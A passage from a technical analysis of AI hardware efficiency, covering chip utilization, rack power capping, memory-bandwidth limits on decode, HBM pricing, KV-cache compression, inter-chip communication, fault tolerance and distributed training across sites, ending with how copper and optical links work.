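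Here *b* is the share of time the chip is busy. An H100 draws about 55% of its rated power in decode, so at *b* = 30% it uses 1.85 times as much energy per token as it would if it were always busy. The CS-3 draws its full rated power in decode, so at *b* = 30% it uses 2.9 times as much. Golden and colleagues estimate that the CS-3 has to be busy 34% of the time to match the energy per token of a cluster of 32 H100s.

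AI agents may raise the share of time that fleets are busy. In a talk transcribed in Chinese in Andy730's *英伟达副总裁Ian Buck：从 Vera Rubin 平台看 Agentic AI 时代的算力演进*, Nvidia vice-president Ian Buck said that services could once count on people pausing to read an answer before typing the next question, while agents go straight on to the next step. This is a plausible argument for higher load, but Buck gave no measurements of how busy fleets are.

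### Power that nobody uses

Data centres can also leave electricity unused. Operators have traditionally reserved enough power for every rack to draw its maximum at once, which seldom happens. In the same talk, Buck said that limiting each rack's power with software allows up to 40% more racks to share one power budget.

Nvidia's post on this software, called MaxLPS, gives the example of a 100-megawatt site where cooling and other overhead take 20 megawatts, losses in the racks take 10, and failures, restarts and checkpointing waste another 10, leaving 60 for AI work. The software monitors how much power each rack draws and lets other racks use the power it leaves unused. In inference tests, this let Nvidia cut the power reserved for each GB200 rack from 125 kilowatts to 90 with the same throughput, so the same power budget supports 39% more racks. For the newer Vera Rubin racks, the cut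 from 136 to 101 kilowatts allows 35% more. The 40% figure is a projection.

In a test described in IT之家's *英伟达展示DSX MaxLPS技术，AI工厂每兆瓦token吞吐量最高提升40%* (2026), the cloud company Lambda ran 19 servers on the power budget of 16 and produced 24% more tokens, less than the 40% maximum in the title. The extra servers alone would account for a 19% increase.

Most of this gain belongs in a forecast of how much AI work a site of a given size can do, not in a forecast of tokens per joule. If a rack draws 90 kilowatts both before and afterwards, each token takes the same energy, and the site has room for more racks. The gain happens only once, because the software can't allocate more power than the site has. A reasonable range for inference is 1.2x (from Lambda's test) to 1.4x.

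Training leaves less power to reclaim. Nvidia says a site that starts out mostly training would hold fewer racks, because each draws more on average. The peak speeds that come with these plans are also a poor basis for forecasts. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia touts benefits of its DSX MaxLPS site power management approach*, Nvidia expects 40,000 Rubin GPUs in a 100-megawatt site to deliver up to 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s in 4-bit inference. That is 40,000 times the chip's peak of 50 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so it assumes 100% utilization.

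## Working out the limit set by memory

Even with flawless software, a chip can be limited to a few percent of its peak speed during decode because it has to wait for memory. The roofline model, a standard tool in computer architecture, gives an upper limit on speed that anyone can calculate from a datasheet.

### The roofline rule

**attainable speed = the smaller of peak speed and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)**

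Operations per byte is the number of FLOP a chip performs for each byte it reads from memory. If this number is below the chip's peak speed divided by its memory bandwidth, the arithmetic units spend some of their time waiting for data.

Realistically, a program has to do 625 operations per byte of data from memory to keep Nvidia's B200 busy. The chip's memory delivers 8 trillion bytes a second, and its ordinary ("dense") speed in 8-bit arithmetic is 5,000 trillion FLOP/s. Nvidia advertises 10,000 trillion FLOP/s, which would raise the requirement to 1,250 operations per byte, but that speed depends on sparsity. A footnote in Nvidia's server specifications puts the dense speed at half the advertised one, and SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA · Blackwell* lists 5,000 trillion FLOP/s for the version of the chip in GB200 racks.

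Prefill meets this requirement easily. The chip reads each 8-bit weight once and uses it for every token in the prompt, doing two FLOP per token, so any prompt longer than about 310 tokens is enough. In decode, each weight the chip reads serves only one new token per user.

### A decode example

A model with 70 billion parameters stored in 8 bits each takes up 70 GB. Suppose each conversation also has a 5 GB KV cache. For a model built like Llama 3 70B, that holds about 30,000 tokens, based on the cache sizes in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*.

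A B200 has 192 GB of memory, so 24 conversations fit beside the weights: (192 − 70) ÷ 5 = 24.4. To write one token for each user, the chip reads the weights once and all 24 caches:

- bytes read: 70 + 24 × 5 = 190 GB
- operations: 24 × 2 × 70 billion = 3,360 billion
- operations per byte: 3,360 ÷ 190 = 17.7

Memory bandwidth of 8 trillion bytes a second limits the chip to 141 trillion FLOP/s on this workload, which is 1.4% of its advertised peak and 2.8% of its dense peak. Each step takes 24 milliseconds, so each user gets about 42 tokens a second and the chip produces about 1,000 in total. Usable memory is slightly lower (NVIDIA lists 180 GB per chip for its B200 servers), which cuts the number of simultaneous conversations to 22 but hardly changes the share of peak.

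Peak speed drops out of the calculation completely when memory is the limit:

**tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token**

Here the chip reads 190 GB for 24 tokens, or 7.9 GB per token. Doubling the peak speed would halve utilization without making decode faster. To speed up decode, designers have to raise the bandwidth or make the model read fewer bytes per token.

Adding memory capacity has limited benefit because each extra conversation brings 140 billion operations but also 5 GB of cache to read, a ratio of 28 operations per byte. Even with unlimited capacity, the chip could not exceed that ratio, which would limit it to 4.5% of its dense peak. The cache is the main obstacle in this example, which is why so much work has gone into shrinking it.

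The memory limit also applies to only part of the chip's time. Prefill for a 30,000-token prompt takes about 0.84 seconds at the dense peak, ignoring attention. Writing a 500-token answer takes 12 seconds, but 24 users share the chip during that time, so each answer uses half a second of chip time. Removing the memory limit would therefore speed up this mix of work by no more than 1.6x. With AI agents, the balance can shift towards decode, because each turn repeats most of the previous prompt and the system can reuse the stored cache instead of running prefill on that part again.

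### Redoing the example with a 2026 model

The example omits the arithmetic of attention. In many models, several attention heads share each cached entry. If eight heads share it, as in Llama 3 70B, each byte of an 8-bit cache supports 16 operations. Attention then adds 80 billion operations per token to the 140 billion already counted, which raises the share of dense peak from 2.8% to 4.4%.

It also assumes that one chip holds the whole model and that every token uses every weight. Neither is true of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek's report on the model, it has 552 billion parameters in its main network and uses 16 billion of them for each token in decode. Its cache takes 890 bytes per token of context, so a 100,000-token conversation needs 89 MB. (A further 196 billion parameters form a lookup table that can sit in the server's ordinary memory.)

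At 8 bits the main network takes 552 GB, so it needs at least three B200s. Suppose a server has eight, with a combined 1,536 GB of memory, 64 trillion bytes a second of memory bandwidth and 40,000 trillion FLOP/s.

| | 70B model, one chip | V4.1-Flash, eight chips | V4.1-Flash, memory full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations at once | 24 | 1,000 | 11,000 |
| Bytes read per step | 190 GB | 641 GB | 1,531 GB |
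| Bytes read per token | 7.9 GB | 0.64 GB | 0.14 GB |
| Operations per byte | 18 | 50 | 230 |
| Share of dense peak | 2.8% | 8% | 37% |
| Tokens per second per user | 42 | 100 | 42 |

With 1,000 conversations, the newer model reads one-twelfth as many bytes per token. The full-memory column is a theoretical ceiling, and the links between the chips would probably limit the server long before it reached that point. However, the table understates speed by assuming that the model reads its whole cache at each step, when it reads only part of it. Storing the weights in 4 bits would raise the 8% to 14%.

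The mixture-of-experts design greatly reduces the FLOP per token, but it also lowers utilization. With 1,000 users, nearly every expert has at least one token to process, so the chips read all 552 GB at every step. Each token uses only 16 billion of the 552 billion parameters, so each weight is used for an average of 29 of the 1,000 tokens. A forecaster who counts the full reduction in FLOP but assumes utilization is unchanged will overestimate the gain.

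### Why the gap has widened

The memory wall is the growing gap between chip speed and memory speed. Ma and Patterson (2026) measured it on Nvidia's GPUs in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*. Between 2012 and 2022, the speed of 64-bit arithmetic grew 80-fold and memory bandwidth only 17-fold, so a chip needed 4.7 times as many operations per byte to stay busy. Both researchers work at Google, which designs its own AI chips.

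In NVIDIA's latest generation, Rubin, compute has again grown faster than memory bandwidth. NVIDIA gives Rubin a dense 8-bit speed of 17,500 trillion FLOP/s, 3.5 times the B200's. It originally listed a bandwidth of 22 trillion bytes a second, but Schilling (2026), in *Für Vera Rubin*, reported that it then lowered the memory speed. NVIDIA's November post lists 19.2 trillion, 2.4 times the B200's. Rubin therefore needs about 910 operations per byte to reach its peak speed. In the decode example, Rubin would hold 43 conversations in its 288 GB of memory and produce 2.9 times as many tokens a second as the B200, but it would use only 2.3% of its peak speed, compared with 2.8% for the B200.

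HBM has improved steadily all the same. Ma and Patterson's figures put the bandwidth of one stack at 128 GB a second in 2013 and 2,048 in 2026, which works out at about 24% a year. The maximum capacity of a stack also rose 16-fold, from 4 to 64 gibibytes. Reading a full stack once takes about 34 milliseconds now, the same as in 2013, and a conventional model that fills its memory has to do that for every token. (Rubin is quicker, at 15 milliseconds, because it uses smaller stacks and runs them faster.)

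The price of HBM rose 35% from 2023 to 2025, both per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth, because taller stacks are harder to manufacture and package. From 2022 to 2025, the price of ordinary DDR4 memory fell 46% per gigabyte and 55% per unit of bandwidth.

Both kinds are made of DRAM, the standard type of working memory, and DRAM chips are getting denser more slowly than they used to. Makers once quadrupled the capacity of a chip every three to six years. Going from the 8-gigabit chips of 2014 to 32-gigabit chips will take more than ten years.

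### The 2026 memory shortage

In 2026 the price of all memory surged. Global DRAM revenue in the third quarter was 369% higher than a year before, while shipments grew only about 4%, according to Counterpoint figures in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year*. This implies that the average price rose about 4.5-fold.

Supply could tighten further. Han (2026) reports in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* that industry sources expect deliveries from the leading makers to shrink by 30% to 50% for two to three quarters. The International Energy Agency, cited in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, expects the HBM shortage to last until at least the end of 2027.

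Price rises seem to be slowing. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives quarterly forecasts from the market researcher TrendForce that compound to a rise of 8% to 31% over 2027. TrendForce also expects HBM4, the memory used in Rubin, to cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit that year, or $6,900 to $12,700 per Rubin chip.

Rising memory prices change what buyers and designers will pay for, though they don't change tokens per joule. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) estimates that memory and flash storage will take 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. At those shares, a technique that halves the memory needed per user saves more money than one that halves the arithmetic. Ma and Patterson regard the 2026 price surge as temporary and expect HBM and ordinary DRAM prices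 to diverge again.

### Moving the arithmetic closer to the memory

An HBM stack sits on a base die, a chip that handles the stack's traffic. One proposal is to put arithmetic units on that die so that data doesn't have to travel to the main processor. Ma and Patterson estimate a power saving of 2x to 3x. Bandwidth stays the same because the interface to the memory doesn't change, so decode gets no faster when bandwidth is the limit. If moving data takes 70% of the energy in decode and all of that shrinks by 2x to 3x, total energy falls by 1.5x to 1.9x.

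Custom 3D stacking places memory and logic on top of each other with a wider and denser connection than HBM's, which raises both bandwidth and bandwidth per watt. The main obstacle is heat, because a stack has less surface to cool than chips laid side by side. One way to reduce heat is to run the arithmetic units at low voltage and clock speed. This could work for decode, since the 70-billion-parameter example used only 141 trillion of the B200's 5,000 trillion FLOP/s. Custom stacking would also tie designers to one memory interface unless the industry agreed on a standard.

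Both designs are forms of processing near memory, which Ma and Patterson credit with 2x to 5x the bandwidth per watt of standard memory. Processing *in* memory, where the arithmetic units share a die with the memory cells, could deliver 5x to 10x. But logic built in a process meant for DRAM is slower and uses more power, and software has to cut the model into pieces of 32 to 64 MB that rarely interact. The 70 GB model would need more than a thousand such pieces, compared with three to five for processing near memory. In Ma and Patterson's experience, this makes processing in memory impractical for language models in data centres, though it might suit phones.

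The 2x to 5x range already covers the base-die and 3D designs, so a forecaster should not multiply it by the savings claimed for each.

### Flash and on-chip memory

High-bandwidth flash stacks the memory used in solid-state drives the way HBM stacks DRAM. SanDisk proposed it, and SK Hynix has joined the development. One stack would hold 512 GB, about ten times as much as a 48 GB HBM4 stack, and read at the same speed. It would draw up to twice the power, so it wouldn't improve bandwidth per watt.

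Flash also wears out when a system writes to it often, and each read takes microseconds and fetches at least 4,096 bytes. Flash suits weights because they don't change during inference. The KV cache changes with every token, so it has to stay in HBM.

In the decode example, moving the 70 GB of weights to flash would leave room for 38 conversations instead of 24, a gain of 1.6x. Two flash stacks could supply the weights fast enough. The benefit is larger for very big models. The largest model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has 1.6 trillion parameters. At 8 bits each, the weights alone would fill nine B200s, but they would fit in four flash stacks. Using fewer chips would also reduce the communication between them. Switching to flash wouldn't avoid the memory shortage, however. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reports a TrendForce forecast that contract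 prices for flash will rise 15–20% in the last quarter of 2026, faster than those for ordinary DRAM.

At the other extreme, some chips keep everything in SRAM, the fast memory built into the processor. Figures collected by Golden and colleagues show that this removes the bandwidth limit.

| Chip | Memory for weights and cache | Bandwidth (trillion bytes/s) | Operations per byte needed |
|---|---|---|---|
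| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 3.35 | 590 |
| Cerebras CS-3 | 44 GB | 21,000 | 6 |
| Groq | 0.23 GB | 80 | 2.4 |

By the roofline rule, the decode example, at 18 operations per byte, would keep both SRAM designs fully busy. But holding the 70 GB model and a single conversation would take about 330 Groq chips, which have to exchange data constantly. Golden and colleagues found that Groq was among the best options for decoding a 70-billion-parameter model if communication took no time, but fell behind once they included it. On a model with 8 billion parameters and few users, Groq took 30% as long per token as the H100, a 3.3x speedup that is far below the 24-fold difference in bandwidth per chip.

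Ma and Patterson think SRAM alone is not enough, and note that both Cerebras and Groq later had to add external DRAM. Nvidia now sells Groq's chips beside its own GPUs, with Groq's chips supplying the bandwidth and the GPUs supplying the capacity.

### Splitting prefill from decode

Software can ease the mismatch without new memory. Because prefill is limited by arithmetic and decode by memory, many operators run them on separate groups of chips. DeepSeek does this for V4.1-Flash, with a third group for processing images. Each group can then grow with its own load, and a long prompt doesn't delay other users' answers.

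The split doesn't lower the bytes read per token in decode. Its larger promise was cheaper hardware, since a chip that only does prefill doesn't need expensive memory. Nvidia designed such a chip, the Rubin CPX, with the GDDR7 memory common in graphics cards. Schilling's *Mit HBM4 anstatt GDDR7* reports that it is now due in early 2027 with HBM4 instead. If so, it will need the same scarce memory as the chips it was supposed to relieve.

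### Shrinking the KV cache

The largest gains so far have come from smaller caches. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* puts the cache of GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, at 618 GB for a 128,000-token conversation in 16-bit numbers, which is larger than its weights. Llama 3 70B needs 43 GB, mostly because its attention heads share cached entries in groups.

DeepSeek has shrunk the cache much further. In a million-token conversation, the larger V4 model needs a tenth of the cache that its predecessor, V3.2, does. V4.1-Flash uses 890 bytes per token, which is a quarter of what the smaller V4 model uses and 1/437 of what DeepSeek's first model needed.

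The design details in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* show where the 890 bytes come from. Each cache entry holds 512 numbers at 4.5 bits and a 128-number search key at 4.25 bits, 356 bytes altogether. The 38 layers that look back over the whole conversation share just four caches, and three of these merge every two tokens into one entry:

**356 × (3 × ½ + 1) = 890 bytes**

If each of the 38 layers kept its own 8-bit cache, the total would be about 24,300 bytes, 27 times as much. Sharing between layers saves a factor of 9.5, merging tokens 1.6 and narrower numbers 1.8. DeepSeek reports that 4-bit storage caused only marginal damage and that the model outperforms its predecessor overall. But the predecessor is smaller and was trained on less data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the cache.

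A cache this small could nearly remove the memory limit. If the 70-billion-parameter model in the example could work with 890 bytes per token, each conversation would need 27 MB instead of 5 GB. The B200 would then reach its full dense speed with about 360 conversations, each getting around 100 tokens a second. Nobody has shown that an ordinary dense model can work with so little cache. With few users, the chip would still spend nearly all its time reading weights.

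Operators can also free HBM by moving and sharing caches. While an agent waits for a web search or a program to finish, its cache takes up HBM without being used. NVIDIA describes moving it to the processor beside the GPU, which in Rubin systems has up to 1.5 TB of ordinary memory and a 1.8 TB/s link to the GPU. At that speed, the 5 GB cache in the example would move in about 3 milliseconds. DeepSeek keeps its main caches on solid-state drives for at least 72 hours, so that a returning user's conversation doesn't need prefill again. To save space, it doesn't store the detailed cache for the most recent 128 tokens, and recomputes it approximately when needed. NVIDIA lists such measures among the causes of the gains measured on Vera Rubin. They save memory and avoid repeated prefill, but they help decode only by fitting in more conversations, which in the example could bring at most 1.6x.

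### How much of the gap each remedy closes

In the example, the B200 needs 625 operations per byte and gets 18, a gap of 35x.

| Remedy | Effect on decode | Status | Can the gain recur? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster HBM | 2.4x from B200 to Rubin, while arithmetic gained 3.5x | On sale | Yes, about 24% a year per stack |
| Arithmetic on the HBM base die | No extra speed, 1.5x–1.9x less energy | Proposed | No |
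| Near-memory processing, including 3D stacking | 2x–5x bandwidth per watt | A few products with ordinary memory | Mostly not |
| High-bandwidth flash | 1.6x in the example, more for very large models | In development | Capacity yes, bandwidth unclear |
| SRAM-only chips | Whole gap on paper, 3.3x measured for Groq | On sale | No |
| Splitting prefill from decode | None on bytes per token | In wide use | No |
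| Smaller KV cache | Up to the whole gap, with many users | In use | Only with new model designs |

So far, software and model design have done more than hardware to narrow the gap between memory bandwidth and arithmetic speed. HBM has become faster, but arithmetic speed has grown more quickly. The gains from near-memory computing are estimates for designs that few customers can buy.

Current models have also already achieved much of the possible cache savings. DeepSeek's four shared caches could at best become one, which would save another 2.5x, and 2-bit entries would save about 2x more if they work in large models. Beyond that, progress depends on models that need less attention. Flash is a partial exception among the hardware remedies because its density still doubles about every three years.

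If near-memory designs reach the market, it is reasonable to expect a one-time gain of 2x to 5x in decode tokens per joule from memory hardware. The 24% yearly growth in HBM bandwidth raises tokens per second per chip, but it improves efficiency only to the extent that energy per byte also falls. A forecast for a service with few users per chip should leave out most of the cache gain, because weights make up nearly all of the bytes read in that case.

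## Working out the limit set by communication between chips

Splitting a model across more chips relieves the memory limit, but the chips then have to wait for each other's data. Few large models can avoid this. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash needs at least three B200s to hold its weights, and a training run uses thousands of chips because a few chips would take years.

### What the chips send

There are several ways to divide the work, and Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe what each one makes the chips exchange.

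| Way of splitting | What each chip or group holds | What it sends |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | A full copy of the model and a share of the data | Gradients, once per training step |
| Tensor parallelism | A slice of every layer | Partial results, within every layer |
| Pipeline parallelism | A few whole layers | Activations forward, gradients back |
| Expert parallelism | Some of a mixture-of-experts model's experts | Each token's data to the chips with its experts, and the results back |

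Large runs combine these methods. Suppose 64 chips share each copy of a 70-billion-parameter model, and 16 such copies train together. The 16-bit gradients take 140 GB per copy, or 2.2 GB per chip. To add them up across copies, chips usually pass partial sums around a ring and then pass the finished sums around again, so each chip sends nearly twice its 2.2 GB share, or about 4 GB, at each step.

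Links inside a server carry hundreds of gigabytes a second, while the network between servers carries tens, so engineers put the heaviest traffic on the fastest links. Expert parallelism makes this difficult because any token may need any expert, so every chip sends data to every other (an "all-to-all" exchange). DeepSeek-V3 spread its experts over 64 GPUs, eight to a server. If tokens had chosen experts evenly, seven-eighths of this traffic would have crossed the slower network, so DeepSeek limited how many servers each token could reach. In a rack where fast links connect 72 GPUs, all 64 could have exchanged data over those links.

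### How links limit the gain from faster chips

If a chip can't compute while it sends data, the time for one step is:

**step time = arithmetic time + bytes sent ÷ link bandwidth**

Suppose a step requires 100 milliseconds of arithmetic and each chip has 10 GB to send. A 100 GB/s link is about as fast as an 800-gigabit network connection, and a B200's scale-up links carry 900 GB/s in each direction.

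| Case | Arithmetic | Sending | Share of time computing | Speed relative to 900 GB/s case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 GB/s links | 100 ms | 100 ms | 50% | 0.56x |
| 900 GB/s links | 100 ms | 11 ms | 90% | 1x |
| 900 GB/s, chip 2x faster | 50 ms | 11 ms | 82% | 1.8x |
| 900 GB/s, chip 8x faster | 12.5 ms | 11 ms | 53% | 4.7x |
| Chip and links both 2x faster | 50 ms | 5.6 ms | 90% | 2x |

Doubling the chip's speed makes each step 1.8 times as fast, and each further doubling gives less, because the sending time stays the same. To keep the full gain, links have to speed up as much as arithmetic, which didn't happen in Nvidia's latest generation. According to the trade publication I-Connect007, Rubin's links top out at 3.6 TB/s per chip, twice the B200's 1.8 TB/s (both figures count the two directions together), while dense 8-bit arithmetic became 3.5 times as fast. In the example, these changes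 would make each step 3.3 times as fast and lower the share of time spent computing from 90% to 84%.

Overlapping computation with communication helps a lot. If a chip could always compute while sending, the step would take only as long as the slower of the two, and 900 GB/s links wouldn't slow the step in the example until the chip was nine times faster. Some traffic allows this, as when Meta's engineers exchange the gradients of finished layers while the backward pass continues through the others. Tensor parallelism allows much less overlap, since a chip often can't start the next operation until the other chips' partial results arrive. Real runs fall somewhere between the two calculations.

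### Why decode waits on latency

Training sends large messages between chips, so the time they take depends mainly on bandwidth. Decode produces one token per user at a time, so its messages are very small and frequent, and the delay before any data arrives matters more than bandwidth. Ma and Patterson explain that most inference before language models ran on a single chip, and that designers built the links between chips for training.

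For the 70-billion-parameter model with 24 users, eight B200s can read the weights and caches in about 3 milliseconds per step. If the model has 80 layers, uses 8,192 16-bit numbers per token, and exchanges partial results twice per layer, each exchange is only 0.4 MB and takes 0.4 microseconds at 900 GB/s. With an additional delay of 5 microseconds each, the 160 exchanges would add 0.87 milliseconds, or 23% of the step. Doubling the bandwidth would speed up decode by 1%, and halving the delay would speed it up by 12%.

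Communication delay matters more as memory improves. If near-memory designs delivered five times the bandwidth, memory reads would take 0.6 milliseconds, but exchanges between chips would still take 0.87, so decode would be only 2.6 times as fast. A forecast that includes the full memory gain must therefore also assume faster communication.

Ma and Patterson propose several remedies:

- Network layouts with more direct connections, such as trees or dragonfly networks, need fewer hops between chips. They may offer less bandwidth in return.
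- Switches can do some of the arithmetic. Adding up values around a ring of eight chips takes 14 sends in a row, while a switch can add them as they arrive and return the total. Nvidia's switches already do this, so part of the gain is already in today's systems.
- Chips can put small incoming messages straight into on-chip memory, and designers can place the arithmetic units closer to the network connection.
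- A spare machine nearby can take over from a failed one, which avoids moving the job to a distant part of the data centre.

They also suggest that a chip could stop waiting for a late message and use an earlier result or made-up data instead, if the answers stay good enough. They don't estimate the gain from any of these ideas. In the example, removing the delay entirely would give 1.3x with today's memory.

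### Losses that grow with the cluster

Because the chips in a training run work in step, one broken chip stops the whole run. If every failure causes a full restart:

**share of time training = 1 − recovery time ÷ time between failures**

Larger clusters fail more often and take longer to restart. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) reports that Meta took 17 seconds to set up the connections between 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds for 98,000. The figures below for the Llama 3 and ByteRobust runs come from *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026).

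| Cluster | GPUs | Time between interruptions | Share of time training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteRobust, three months | 9,600 | Not comparable | 97% |
| Meta, Llama 3 | 16,384 | 3 hours | Over 90% |
| Meta, recurring job | About 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 95–97% |
| Meta, full restarts | About 100,000 | 18 minutes | 44% |
| Meta, partial restarts | About 98,000 | 18 minutes | 80% |

ByteRobust detected 38,236 explicit failures, one every few minutes, so most can't have stopped training for long. The 2.6-hour figure is based on Meta's rate of 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers and assumes eight GPUs per server.

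At that rate, a 100,000-GPU cluster would fail about every 50 minutes, and even without any new method, ten-minute restarts would leave 80% of the time for training. At Salpekar and colleagues' figure of 18 minutes, failures would be almost three times as frequent as this scaling predicts. New clusters may have more faults, and Meta had already removed many causes of failure from the 32,000-GPU job. The 44% is therefore a poor guide to what a mature cluster of that size would lose.

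Meta's remedy is to divide the cluster into 10 to 20 groups, each training its own copy of the model. When a GPU fails, only its group restarts, and the others continue training. The returning group copies the latest weights from a healthy one and contributes a gradient of zero for the step it missed. This cut the stall from ten minutes to three. Salpekar and colleagues measured this reduction in one experiment on 98,000 GPUs, but they tested the effect on accuracy with only 256 GPUs and found no significant harm.

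Some faults produce wrong numbers without stopping anything. Google estimated that this happened every week or two during Gemini's training, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026). Meta traced 37 interruptions caused by numerical errors to seven servers, and finding the cause took several hours to several days.

Slow chips also cause delays. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind test in which eight groups of TPUs ran at different speeds, and waiting for the slowest limited the cluster to 84% of its possible work. Letting the groups run independently raised this to 100%, but average text scores fell from 54.4 to 51.4. Waiting briefly for late groups, using spare time on the network, raised the scores to 55.3 with no loss of speed.

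### Training with less communication

Developers now train across several sites, partly because power supplies and building permits limit the size of each one, as *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* (2026) describes. The links between sites are too slow to exchange data at every training step.

DiLoCo makes the exchanges rarer by having each site train its own copy of the model for many steps. The sites then average how their copies have changed from the common starting point and treat that average as one large correction. DeepMind's newer version splits the model into 24 pieces and exchanges one piece per step in the background, so each piece is synchronized every 24 steps.

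In announcing *Decoupled DiLoCo*, Douillard (2026) says it needs 0.84 gigabits a second to train across eight data centres, compared with 198 for conventional training, in simulations of a 5-billion-parameter model. The lower figure includes compressing the exchanged numbers to 4 bits. At 16 bits the method needs 3.3 gigabits a second, so exchanging numbers less often cuts the bandwidth 60-fold, and compression cuts it another 4-fold. His other headline comparison is 88% useful time against 27% for a system that can't continue on fewer chips after a failure. The paper's stronger baseline can continue on fewer chips, and it reaches 58%. Both simulations assume 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year, while Meta's 32,000-GPU job had about one interruption per GPU every nine or ten years.

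The real test used a 12-billion-parameter model trained across four US regions connected at 2–5 gigabits a second. Training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional methods over the same links, though the DeepMind team calls the comparison "somewhat contrived" because a serious project would have reserved more bandwidth.

Accuracy falls only slightly when training is split across a few sites. A 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens in eight groups averaged 69.8% on text benchmarks, against 70.1% for conventional training. With 16 groups and a 2-billion-parameter model, text scores dropped by only 0.6 points, but vision scores fell from 38.2 to 33.6. Larger models may lose less accuracy. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) predicts that training with two copies beats conventional training above several billion parameters,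 and runs with 4 and 10 billion parameters matched this prediction.

Compression has a sharper limit. On the 2-billion-parameter model, sending 4-bit numbers raised the loss by 0.09%, but sending 2-bit numbers raised it by 32%. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) still trained a 72-billion-parameter model with 2-bit numbers in *Covenant-72B*. Their method sends only the 64 largest changes in each block of 4,096 and saves the rest to add to the next round of changes, so most of the information arrives eventually. Each value sent takes 2 bits plus 12 to mark its position, which makes a block 146 times smaller than it would be with every value sent at 32 bits. The sites exchanged these compressed blocks every 30 steps.

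Covenant-72B was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens at up to 20 sites, each with at least eight B200s, connected over the ordinary internet. Every 20 minutes of computing required 70 seconds of communication. The model scored higher than Llama 2 70B on MMLU (67.1% vs. 65.6%) but lower on HellaSwag, a test of common sense (80.6% vs. 84.3%). The two models were trained on different data, so these scores can't isolate the effect of the training method.

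| Run | Largest model | Sites or groups | Efficiency | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, quality tests | 9 billion parameters | 8 | No geographic test at this size | Matches conventional training |
| Lidin and colleagues | 72 billion | Up to 20 | 94.5% of time computing | Mixed, no controlled comparison |
| Avraham and colleagues | 8.6 billion | 330 machines over 40 days | 63% of a conventional H100 cluster | Slightly worse |
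| Three supercomputers | Small | 3 | 6% communication overhead | About 6% higher loss |

The last row comes from *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026), where three sites exchanged updates only every 1,000 steps. Perplexity, another measure of prediction error, was 34.7, compared with 28.2 for a single site. This increase in error is much larger than the one caused by 4-bit arithmetic. Avraham and colleagues had a harder task because they also split the model's layers between home computers and had to shrink the activations about a hundredfold.

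Frontier training is far larger than any of these runs. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) extrapolates from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies to models up to 300 times as large. This software mostly lets a developer use more chips and power in one run than it otherwise could. It adds little to tokens per joule where fast links already keep chips busy.

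### How far copper can carry the signal

The size of a scale-up domain depends on how far its fastest links reach. Electrical signals fade along a wire, and fade sooner at higher speeds. Engineers measure the loss in decibels (dB), where every 10 dB cuts the signal's power to a tenth. Today's fastest copper lanes carry about 200 gigabits a second, and Astera Labs' *The 1.2-Meter Challenge* puts their total loss budget at 40 dB, which leaves one ten-thousandth of the original power.

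Hot Chips' *AI Rack Tutorial* (2025) lists losses of 0.19 to 0.34 dB per inch in copper cable and about 1.4 dB per inch in a circuit board. If boards and connectors use half the loss budget, the remaining 20 dB allows 1.5 to 2.7 metres of cable. Demonstrations fall in this range. Semiconductor Engineering's *Achieving Reliable 2m+ DAC Connectivity For AI Scale Networks* describes stable signals over 2 metres, and Marvell has shown 2.5 metres with a chip that tolerated 48 dB of loss.

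A rack's equipment is about 1.25 metres tall, so plain copper can connect everything in one rack but not a row of racks. Moving power supplies and cooling into neighbouring racks makes room for more than today's 72 GPUs, but requires cable runs of up to 1.75 metres.

Cables with signal-boosting chips can carry data further. Marvell has demonstrated one that carries 800 gigabits a second over 9 metres, enough to span seven racks, or about 500 GPUs at today's density. But each B200 would need nine such cables for its scale-up links, or 648 per rack. Google's 9,216-chip pods rely on optical links between racks.

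Faster lanes will shorten copper's reach again. Meta's study of 448-gigabit lanes, *Meta LR Scale up channel 448G feasibility* (OIF, 2025), assumes cables that attach right beside the chip at both ends, to avoid losses in the circuit board. According to *Beyond 224G*, from the cable maker Molex, there is no clear standard yet for these speeds. Dally told the National Academies workshop in 2024 that link speeds had plateaued after rising rapidly, and named optical links between GPUs as one way to get past the plateau.

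## Estimating what optical links can add

A scale-up domain too large for copper cables needs optical links. These links could improve efficiency by using less energy per bit, or by letting several hundred GPUs work together as closely as 72 do now. Inside the domain, the larger number of GPUs matters far more than the energy savings.

### How an optical link works

Data leaves a processor through hundreds of slow connections. A circuit called a SerDes (serializer/deserializer) merges them into a few fast lanes of about 200 gigabits a second each. A copper link sends these lanes down a wire, while an optical link converts them to light and back:

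1. A laser supplies a steady beam.
2. A modulator varies the brightness of the beam to match the bits. Many new designs use microrings, tiny silicon loops that each act on one colour of light, so one fibre can carry several colours at once.
3. A glass fibre carries the light. It loses less than 0.3 dB per kilometre, about what copper cable loses in an inch.
4. A photodetector turns the light into a weak current, and an amplifier turns the current into a usable voltage.
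5. A second SerDes splits the fast lanes back into slow ones for the receiving chip.

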